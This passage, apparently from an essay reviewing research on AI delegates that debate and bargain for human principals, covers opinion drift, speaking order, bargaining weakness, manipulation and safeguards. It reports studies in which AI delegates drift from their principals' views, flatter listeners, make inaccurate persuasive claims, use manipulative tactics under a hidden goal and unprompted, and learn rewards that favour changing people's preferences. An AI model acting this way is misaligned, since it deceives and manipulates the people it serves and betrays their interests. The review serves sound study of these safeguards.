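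The third agent hardly moved, while the partisan agents moved towards it. When it leaned towards one party, the other party's agent moved the most. The partisan agents moved the same way when the third agent was absent, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate, whereas the like-minded people in the Colorado experiment became more extreme.

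To test whether the model's leaning caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the leaning. They collected 2,000 answers from an agent with a chosen political outlook and trained the model on them, which took less than ten minutes. In new debates, agents with the same kinds of life stories as before drifted towards the new outlook. A company that trains the model behind a parliament's delegates could therefore influence where their debates end without changing anyone's instructions.

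Later studies found similar patterns. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents moved gradually towards the neutral position while Democratic and neutral agents stayed roughly where they were. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) covers 362 debates between agents running on a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The agents had no instructions to seek consensus, but after three rounds their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88.

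People do converge when they talk, so convergence among agents is best compared with convergence in real groups. *DEBATE* (2025) recorded conversations among 2,788 people in 697 groups of four, and each person's private opinions before and after. Agents playing these people converged faster and more completely than the people had. Training the models on the human conversations made them more realistic on measures of stance.

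A delegate may also never adopt its principal's position. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with different personas drafted a constitution. One of them, the Hegemon, was supposed to be an adversary, but in two of the six model families it agreed with everyone from its first message. Comparing a delegate's position before and after a debate would reveal drift but not this failure, so a principal with unpopular views should probably read the opening statement too.

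The budget discussions give some reason for optimism, since delegates on more recent models pulled the result towards their principals. But most of the principals were simulated, and the models may have had no strong leaning on the topics.

### Who speaks first

Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen, in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested how much the order of speaking affects a verdict. They used the 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In debates of up to four rounds, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash argued over who was to blame. The models either answered at the same time and then read each other's explanations, or answered in turn, so the second speaker had already seen the first one's verdict.

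When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. It did so in 3.1 per cent of its debates with Claude and 0.6 per cent of those with Gemini, while the other two changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. But when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, nearly 90 per cent of the debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with about 40 per cent when it answered first. The researchers estimated that for each model that had already given a particular verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose that verdict rose about ninefold. The effect on Claude was close to zero.

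When Sachdeva and van Nuenen used the system prompt to tell the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often. They didn't agree more often, apparently because they switched to verdicts that still differed. GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible. All three models are now old, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

The speaking position that had the advantage varied between experiments. In these debates, the first speaker had the advantage when a conformist model followed it, while in the budget discussions the last speaker did. The difference may come from how the discussions ended. A moral debate stopped as soon as the models agreed, so a quick concession by the second speaker settled it. In the budget discussions, the Policy Writer waited until everyone had spoken. In the constitution experiment, order affected only the influence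 of whichever agent spoke first. A value parliament could run a debate in several orders and also have its delegates write their opening positions simultaneously.

### Training models to reach agreement

A designer can train a model to negotiate between personas that stay fixed, as in pure bargaining, rather than drift. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Negotiate* with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They wrote 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that cares about cutting costs and another that cares about quality. Two copies of the model each took one persona and talked for up to seven turns, looking for a solution that served both.

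After each turn, a second model judged whether the negotiation had reached agreement on a concrete plan. If it had, the negotiator wrote up the plan and the judge scored it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation that ended without agreement scored 0. For each dilemma the researchers ran eight negotiations and adjusted the negotiator to make the dialogue from the higher-scoring ones more likely.

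During training, the share of negotiations that reached agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A separate judge preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in about 57 to 63 per cent of the comparisons that it decided consistently. In one test case, a client tells his therapist that he committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wanted to protect confidentiality and the other wanted justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed that the therapist guide the client to come forward voluntarily.

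That is a sensible answer if the client agrees, but the training goal is strange for a delegate. A principal would rather have no deal than a bad one, yet this model learned from a score that rated any deal at least as high as none, whatever the personas would have had without one. In bargaining theory terms, the researchers put the disagreement point at the bottom of the scale for both sides. The score also measured Collective Agency, a value neither principal had chosen, and the researchers did not measure how much of what each persona wanted it received. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

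### How well models bargain

Agents that agree easily might still make good bargains if each gave way on what it cared about least. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value of between 10 cents and a dollar for each of the other colours. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, each blue chip the first trades to the second creates 70 cents for them to share.

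The team recruited 216 people and divided them among versions of the game with two, three and four colours. In the three-colour version, groups of people captured on average 59 per cent of the largest possible gain. Groups of language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did about as well, with up to 62 per cent. A program written for this game, which worked out the others' likely values from their past decisions, did better still. People and models reached similar totals but traded differently. People proposed trades that looked fair, and other people often turned them down. GPT-4o proposed trades that were generous to the other side, and other copies of it accepted most of them. Both models are old, and they played only among themselves. A generous negotiator loses little when everyone else is generous too, and the game didn't test how one would do against a tough human.

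Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied why a model makes concessions. They had two agents negotiate the sale of a car on ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had fixed, private weights for the terms. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A score of 0 meant that an agent did no better than walking away, and 1 meant that it got its ideal deal.

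When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. This knowledge should have helped the seller get a better deal. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities, often early in the talks, but they then offered the other side what it wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price also followed the first price anyone mentioned much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

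The researchers tried requiring each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no more efficient. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, so newer models may do better.

Bargaining with fixed values is supposed to protect a principal from a delegate that can be persuaded to change its values, but these car sellers kept their values and lost anyway. Reading a delegate's reasons wouldn't be much protection either, because the car sellers' reasons would have looked well informed. In the experiment for *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players of a negotiation game could hand a move to an AI delegate and read its reasons, but they couldn't veto the move.

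The principal's instructions also matter. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them, and the results varied more than in negotiations between people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms in a supply chain, therefore isolates the model's skill by giving every agent the same goal and comparing its deals with those that ideal bargainers would reach. In a value parliament, people who write good instructions would have an advantage in addition to any from the model's skill, much as Sanders and Young thought fluent speakers do in ordinary debate.

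### Deliberating, bargaining or agreeing

Agents that say they agree or disagree may not have changed their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Chen Qian (2026) measured what agents said separately from what they chose. Groups of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 survey questions on politics and society. For each reply, Qian told the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile, and recorded how much it said it agreed and which answer it now preferred.

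Under friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. Yet their final answers matched their first in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, so the instructions changed the tone much more than the positions. These models had no principals and were giving their own opinions. That may be why they kept their positions while Taubenfeld's partisans, who had started from views other than the model's own, did not.

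By this standard, few of the AI delegates deliberated. Habermolt's agents voted without arguing or trading, so the platform is closer to aggregation with an interview beforehand. The agents that discussed AI swarms merely agreed. The budget delegates competed, and stubborn ones did better, as they would in bargaining. But they had nothing to bargain with because they couldn't refuse a deal, and the Policy Writer would produce a budget whatever they did. The car buyers and sellers did bargain, though the sellers did it badly.

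The moral debates come closest to deliberation, since models changed their verdicts after reading reasons and sometimes adopted values their opponents had cited. But GPT-4.1 almost never changed a verdict it had already given and readily agreed with its opponent when it spoke second, and the reasons given can't explain most of that difference.

To show that a delegate was deliberating for someone, researchers would need to find that it changed its position for good arguments but not for bad ones, and that its principal reacted in the same way. Qian began testing the first part by replacing arguments with filler text of the same length. Two models endorsed their earlier reasoning less strongly after a real argument than after filler, though they rarely changed their answers. Testing the second part requires people. After a debate, researchers could show each principal the arguments that did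 and didn't move their delegate, and see whether the principal responds as the delegate did.

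## When persuasion between delegates becomes manipulation

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the arguments that convince language models with those that convince people. It used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. The study took 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

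People responded more to replies that raised something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the people. An opponent who learns what persuades one delegate could therefore persuade many, using arguments that would not convince the delegates' principals. Whether that would be manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

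### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a listener's ability to reason. In rational persuasion, by contrast, the speaker is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can weigh and reject. Deception is a form of manipulation, but coercion is different because it takes options away. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs the listener even when it fails, and that it may also leave the listener worse off when it succeeds.

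According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, a manipulator brings about a faulty mental state, such as a fear out of proportion to the danger. This is often easiest to do by exploiting a weakness the listener already has. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) treat manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weak points without their noticing.

These accounts agree about a salesman who invents a deadline, but they disagree when the argument is true. Suppose a delegate in the canteen speaks for a diner who wants the curry only because it is cheap. The delegate learns that another diner grew up on a pig farm and still feels guilty about it, so it truthfully tells that diner's delegate how the canteen's supplier keeps its pigs. It would have talked about cholesterol to somebody else.

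If manipulation means bypassing reason, this isn't manipulation, because the argument is true and relevant and the listener can think it over. If it means exploiting a weakness, the answer depends on whether the diner sees his guilt as his conscience, in which case the argument appealed to one of his values, or as an old wound that distorts his judgement. Only he can say which. If manipulation means hidden influence, the curry delegate is a manipulator, since it concealed why it chose this argument. By that definition, a teacher who picks an example because a particular pupil likes football, without saying so, is also a manipulator.

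Michael Klenk's (2022) account fits this case better. He argues that manipulators are careless, meaning they want their influence to work but don't care whether it gives the listener a good reason. The curry delegate is careless in this sense. However, the account depends on what the speaker cares about, which is hard to establish for a language model.

A parliament's designer could more easily ask whether the listener would still have changed his vote if he had known why the delegate chose this argument and what it left out. If the delegate knew that the supplier was about to move its pigs to open fields, the diner would feel cheated. If the delegate left out nothing that matters, the diner has received a good reason from someone with no interest in pigs. The test isn't perfect, since a frightening story can frighten people who know its purpose, but knowing the purpose seems to help. *A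 light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, and one version told people which answer the AI had instructions to push. Everyone in a parliament already knows whom each delegate speaks for, so the more serious danger is what the delegate leaves out.

### How a stubborn delegate wins

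A delegate can lose a great deal without anyone manipulating it. In the budget example, x is the share of the money that goes to B's project. A wants x to be 0, B wants it to be 1, and with fixed values they split the money evenly. Now suppose the delegates argue for ten rounds before they bargain. In each round A's delegate closes a tenth of the gap between what it wants and what B wants, while B's delegate never moves. A's delegate wants 0.1 after one round, 0.19 after two, and after n rounds it wants

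1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is about 0.65 after ten.

Suppose a delegate's score for a deal is 1 minus the distance between that deal and what the delegate now wants. If B's project gets a share x above 0.65, A's delegate now scores 1.65 − x, and B's delegate still scores x. If both score 0 without a deal, the product of their scores is largest at x = 0.83. A's principal still wants B's project to get nothing, so the deal is worth 0.17 to her instead of 0.5. Her loss of 0.33 is larger than B's loss in the earlier example, when A threatened B.

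The result depends on how much each delegate moves compared with the other.

| Gap closed per round | A's delegate ends up wanting | B's delegate ends up wanting | Deal | Worth to A's principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither moves | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 10%, B 10% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 10%, B 5% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| A 10%, B 0% | 0.65 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Judged by these original values, each principal does better if their own delegate moves less, whatever the other side does. This fits the success of uncooperative agents in Google DeepMind's budget discussions. The loss is also hard to detect during the talks. A's delegate now aims for 0.65, so it scores the final deal at 0.83 and would report a good result.

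The statistician Morris DeGroot published a general model of this process in 1974. Each member of a group holds a numerical opinion and divides a fixed amount of trust among all the members, including themselves. In every round, each member's new opinion is the average of everyone's current opinions, weighted by how much that member trusts each person. In the budget example, A's delegate gives itself a weight of 0.9 and B's delegate 0.1, while B's delegate gives itself a weight of 1.

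If all the delegates listen to one another, directly or through others, they normally end up with a single opinion to which everyone has contributed. But if one delegate trusts only themselves, the others gradually adopt that delegate's opinion, however many of them there are. Suppose 99 delegates want 0 and trust all hundred delegates equally, and one stubborn delegate wants 1. The 99 close only 1 per cent of the remaining gap in each round, so after ten rounds they want slightly less than 0.1. They pass 0.5 after 69 rounds and 0.9 after 230, which AI delegates could get through in an afternoon. If there are stubborn delegates on both sides, the rest settle somewhere between them, at a point that depends on how much they trust each one.

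### Learning or loss

The DeGroot model doesn't represent the content of arguments. B's delegate could repeat one argument ten times and A's would move every time, even though repeating an argument adds no evidence. A sensible delegate would move once, to 0.1, which would make the deal worth 0.45 to its principal, and any further concession would be a loss.

If B's delegate has ten different arguments, it matters what they are about. Suppose A's principal wants a bus service so old people can reach the hospital, and B's project is a clinic. If the arguments show that the clinic would help more old people than the bus, A's principal has reason to want the clinic too, and 0.17 understates what she gets. If they instead persuade her delegate that young people's health matters more, she has lost most of the budget to a value she doesn't hold, unless the arguments would have persuaded her as well.

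Even if she hears the arguments and also comes to want x to be 0.65, she may not gain from having a persuaded delegate. That delegate starts bargaining from 0.65 and then concedes more, so its deal, at 0.83, is 0.17 away from what she now wants. A stubborn delegate would have got an even split, which is only 0.15 away. The persuaded delegate serves her better only if the arguments would have taken her past two thirds. She would do best with a delegate that could learn from the debate without conceding anything beyond 0.65.

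### Influence over the values that judge it

Whoever trains an AI system to please people faces a similar problem, because the system may be able to change what pleases them. The standard model of AI decision-making uses a single reward function to score each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) replaces it with a family of reward functions, each representing preferences the person might have, and lets the system's actions change which one the person has. The same step can then score well by the person's old preferences and badly by the new ones.

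They show that existing training methods may systematically reward a system for questionable influence. In the budget example, this could happen if a company trains an AI mediator to maximise the delegates' satisfaction after a deal. If nobody changes their mind, the two delegates score 0.5 each, for a total of 1. If A's delegate moves to 0.65, they score about 0.83 each, for a total of 1.65. If the mediator helps B convert A's delegate completely, the total is 2. The mediator would learn to favour conversions, and the more open-minded side would be easier to convert.

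Scoring the deal by the original values removes this incentive, because A's 0.17 and B's 0.83 add up to 1, the same as before. But it also gives the mediator no credit when a diner who had never cared about pigs comes to care about them and is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

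### How well AI persuades people

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot argued from evidence, so it seemed possible that AI would be better at correcting people than at misleading them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. People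 rated the AI that argued for the theory as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Tailoring the argument to the person's opinions and background added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Model versions that made more checkable claims changed more minds.

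The extra claims were less often true. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the usual rate. Making false claims doesn't seem to have increased persuasion in itself, since one model made more of them when told to make things up but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model gets more claims wrong when it has to produce many quickly.

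In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research the issues beforehand, and offered cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

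The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with these limits and 37 without them. People were nearly as likely to feel lied to by an accurate speaker as by an inaccurate one, and accurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as inaccurate ones.

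Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. People who vote straight after a debate would therefore act on opinions that most of them will not keep. Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated.

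Few of these results involve manipulation in the sense of appeals to fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues tested such tactics with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, and for some participants they also told it to use manipulative tactics. On public policy, the model used at least one such tactic in 30 per cent of its messages with that instruction and in 9 per cent without it. Both versions changed more minds than a set of one-sided information cards, but did not differ significantly from each other. On health supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the other.

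Flattery may also help persuaders. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders who flattered the listener succeeded more often, although some may have flattered people they had already persuaded.

These findings matter for a parliament even if only AI delegates debate, because a delegate must explain any change of value it asks its principal to ratify. If it sends her forty claims in favour of the change, she may approve for the same reason that people in the experiments changed their minds. The delegate should therefore probably keep its message short.

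### Persuasion between AI agents

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes something close to a DeGroot model with a stubborn member. The researchers placed 18 to 42 agents in networks taken from Twitter, where they discussed a policy statement in posts and replies for ten rounds. A persuader kept its belief fixed at 1, while the others could change theirs. After each round, the researchers asked every agent for its view and measured it by the probabilities the model gave to seven options, which let them detect small shifts. They ran the experiment 4,400 times on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

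With one persuader, just over half of the GPT-4o agents moved at least 0.1 towards its position and ended on its side. The persuader had less success in the most densely connected network, perhaps because agents there also heard a lot from one another. Agents not instructed to persuade anyone spread the persuader's position by repeating it, though hearing it from them had less effect than hearing it directly from the persuader.

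With a rival persuader added on the other side, more than half of the GPT-4o agents started out neutral and swung back and forth. On average, opinions ended near what the model would have said with no discussion. This resembles the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues found among partisan agents, although the GPT-4o agents had no principals and their starting opinions came from their place in the network.

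Telling an agent to manipulate has had no consistent effect so far. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) reports 480 debates of 20 rounds on whether people are the main cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One agent had a position to argue, and in half the debates it was also told to manipulate and persuade the other. On a scale from 0 to 6, the listener moved by 0.50 on average without the instruction and by 0.32 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction named no tactics, so an agent with a detailed plan might do better.

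Which model was listening mattered more. Luna hardly moved, while Gemini moved 0.6 to 0.9 points towards the view that climate change is mainly natural. The persuaders that had to argue for natural causes also moved, from 2.6 to 3.9 on a scale where 6 means full agreement that people are the cause. A principal who sends a delegate to convert others may therefore find that the delegate has moved towards the view it was arguing against. Both models are small and fast, and the debates covered only one topic.

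Persuasion might also affect what an agent does later, on tasks unrelated to the argument. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss a controversial claim and then write code or do web research. After a persuasive conversation, agents spent 56 per cent longer on web research than after a neutral one, and visited more sites. But the effect was much the same whether or not the agent had changed its stated view. Agents that had no conversation behaved more like those in the persuasive group, so the neutral group may have been the unusual one.

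A second test gives clearer results. When Jeong and colleagues told an agent, just before the task, that it believed the claim, it made about 28 per cent fewer searches than when they told it that it disbelieved the claim. Most of these runs used GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model. If larger models behave the same way, a delegate that picks up a view in one debate could serve its principal differently in a later debate on another subject. A parliament could prevent this by starting each delegate afresh from its principal's record.

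Agents may try such methods without instruction. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated an election in which agents playing candidates and voters used most of the 25 persuasion techniques studied, including vagueness and distraction, without being asked to. The study covered only 11 simulations and did not measure whether any of the techniques worked.

### Safeguards

A parliament could give every delegate the same persuasive ability by running them all on one model and limiting how many words or claims each may use in a round. The debaters' results suggest that such limits work, since AI lost its lead once it had to write at a human pace. The limits would also help a group that cannot afford the best model, but a group with a complicated case may need more words than they allow. Equal ability would not have helped A's principal, because B's delegate won the budget by refusing to change its position,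 which did not depend on skill. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn in their 2026 study of expert persuaders that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

A third party that checked delegates' claims would catch many falsehoods. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23 to 6 per cent. The increase in belief those arguments produced fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while arguing against the theories remained about as effective as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories it was told to promote, even without the accuracy instruction.

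The remaining 4.6 points came mainly from true statements that gave a false impression. A checker that examines an argument claim by claim would pass all of these statements, as it would pass the curry delegate's account of the pigs. Opposing delegates are better able to notice what an argument leaves out, if they have time to reply. No checker can settle whether a pig's pain matters as much as a dog's, and much of a value parliament's debate would be about such questions.

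Open records would let principals see whether a delegate changed position after a new argument or after the tenth repetition of an old one. But the records would miss some changes. In the network experiments, agents openly reversed their position in only 0.18 per cent of messages, although researchers found by questioning them privately that many had changed their positions. The parliament would need to ask each delegate for its position after every round and record what that delegate had read.

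Records of debates would also help manipulators. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would persuade someone most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the effect of a much larger model. A parliament that published its debates in full would give manipulators the same kind of data about its delegates. It could instead show each principal their own delegate's record and let auditors see the rest.

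Fixing each side's bargaining weight before the discussion prevents a good speaker from gaining weight, but not from changing what another delegate bargains for. Suppose A has 90 per cent of the weight in the budget example. With fixed values, B's project gets 0.1 and A's principal gets 0.9. After ten rounds of argument, A's delegate wants B's project to get 0.65, and has enough weight to secure that, which leaves A's principal with 0.35. To prevent this, the parliament would also have to fix the position from which each delegate bargains, and change it only when the principal agrees.

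Another safeguard is to expose a delegate who has changed its mind to the opposing arguments before the change counts. There is some evidence that this works on people. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that it had misled them and corrected its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. It is reassuring that falsehoods can be corrected, but the result also shows how much influence the last speaker has, which is another reason to run debates in more than one order.

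A delegate that averages what it hears would still drift from its original position. If A's delegate hears a defender of that position in every round and trusts the defender as much as it trusts B's delegate, it wants 0.45 after ten rounds instead of 0.65. Its principal gets 0.28, which is better than 0.17 but well short of 0.5. The test protects her fully only if the delegate weighs the arguments themselves.

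Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, suggest a way to check this. They start from the idea that a good judge is open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins. They took 15 appeal cases on which human judges had disagreed, asked stronger and weaker models to write arguments for each side, and measured how much an AI judge's decision depended on which model argued which side.

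A parliament could test why a delegate changed its mind by having the advocates swap sides and repeat the debate. If A's delegate moves towards whichever position the better advocate defends, it is responding to skill and should keep its original position. If it moves towards B's position whoever argues for it, the argument may be good, or the underlying model may have favoured that position from the start. The parliament could distinguish these by asking the same model for its opinion without assigning it a principal or showing it a debate. Each test requires at least one more debate, so a parliament would probably reserve it for changes of mind that would alter the result.
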